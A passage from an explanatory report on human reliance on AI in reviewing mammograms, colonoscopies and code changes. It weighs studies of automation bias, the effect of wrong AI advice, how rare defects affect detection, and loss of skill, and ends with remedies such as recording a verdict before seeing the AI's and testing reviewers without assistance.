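The calculations so far assume that people review an item the same way whether or not an AI has checked it, which is doubtful. In *Automation bias in action*, ten British screening radiologists read 60 mammograms without AI and again with it six weeks later. On the cancers the AI missed, their median recall fell from 71% to 39%.

If the absence of an AI flag reduced human detection by the same proportion in the invented example, the human would catch about 38% of the serious defects that the AI missed, instead of 70%. If both reviewed every item, 3.7 serious defects would go undetected even if the human acted on every correct flag, compared with three for the human alone. With triage, about 4.2 would go undetected.

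That is probably too pessimistic for ordinary use. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately chose its 60 cases to include 14 in which the AI had missed the cancer. Sánchez treats the result as an early signal. But companies keep human reviewers to catch the cases the AI misses, so even a much smaller effect would matter.

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* reports a larger test, in which AI support lowered the share of cancers that pairs of radiologists caught from 81% to 75%. With AI, they found 16 cancers they had missed without it but missed 39 they had found. Their false alarm rate also fell, from 33% to 14%. In terms of signal detection theory, they became better at telling cancer from non-cancer (d′ rose from about 1.3 to 1.8) but caught fewer cancers because their threshold for reporting it rose. Half of the women in the study had cancer,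 which had probably made the radiologists too quick to report it, and the AI was set up for normal screening, where cancer is rare. The drop in cancers caught may therefore be due more to the AI correcting their threshold than to over-reliance.

People can do worse with wrong advice than with none. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside ratings that supposedly came from an AI. When the rating was wrong, the share of mammograms they rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The ratings were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, far more often than those of a system in clinical use. People can also ignore good advice. In a trial with 50 doctors, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

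Training may not solve the problem. Another trial gave wrong suggestions to doctors who had all completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI, and the suggestions still made their reasoning worse. (Without an untrained group, the trial can't show whether the training helped at all.)

In code review, Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk because teams could treat a clean AI review as a guarantee. They have also seen fewer merged changes need bug fixes later, which is encouraging, but this measure doesn't distinguish small bugs from serious ones.

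Having people read only what the AI has passed adds to the problem by making defects rarer. In the invented example, about one item in ten has a defect of some kind. After the AI removes everything it flags, only about one in eighty does. In the experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, a similar drop, from one target in ten images to one in a hundred, nearly doubled the share of targets that people missed. Triage has the opposite effect, because serious defects are eight times as common among the items it sends to people as they are overall. A company could also have people record their own verdict before they see the AI's, so that they can't just adopt it.

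### Loss of skill

People may also get worse at reviewing without AI once they are used to it. Most of the evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible growths on the screen during the examination. Sánchez reports a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% in examinations done without AI.

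Other things changed besides the AI. Venet Osmani, quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have been busier. Differences between the patients could also have contributed.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

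| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times the odds before (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate of 0.69 lies outside that interval, so a loss that large is unlikely to have occurred in Norway. But the Norwegian trial didn't count polyps under 5 mm. AI helps a lot with small growths, and if doctors stop looking for those themselves, the trial would have missed it.

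Code reviewers could lose knowledge as well as attention. Adams and colleagues note that review spreads knowledge of the code among engineers. They consider the trade-off favourable at present because RADAR handles changes unlike those people usually review, but they warn that this could change as automation expands. The loss would matter most for flaws that break an unwritten rule, because knowing the project is the main advantage a person might have in finding them. Sánchez suggests regularly checking how clinicians perform without assistance. A software company could test its reviewers in the same way by giving them some changes with seeded defects and no AI comments.
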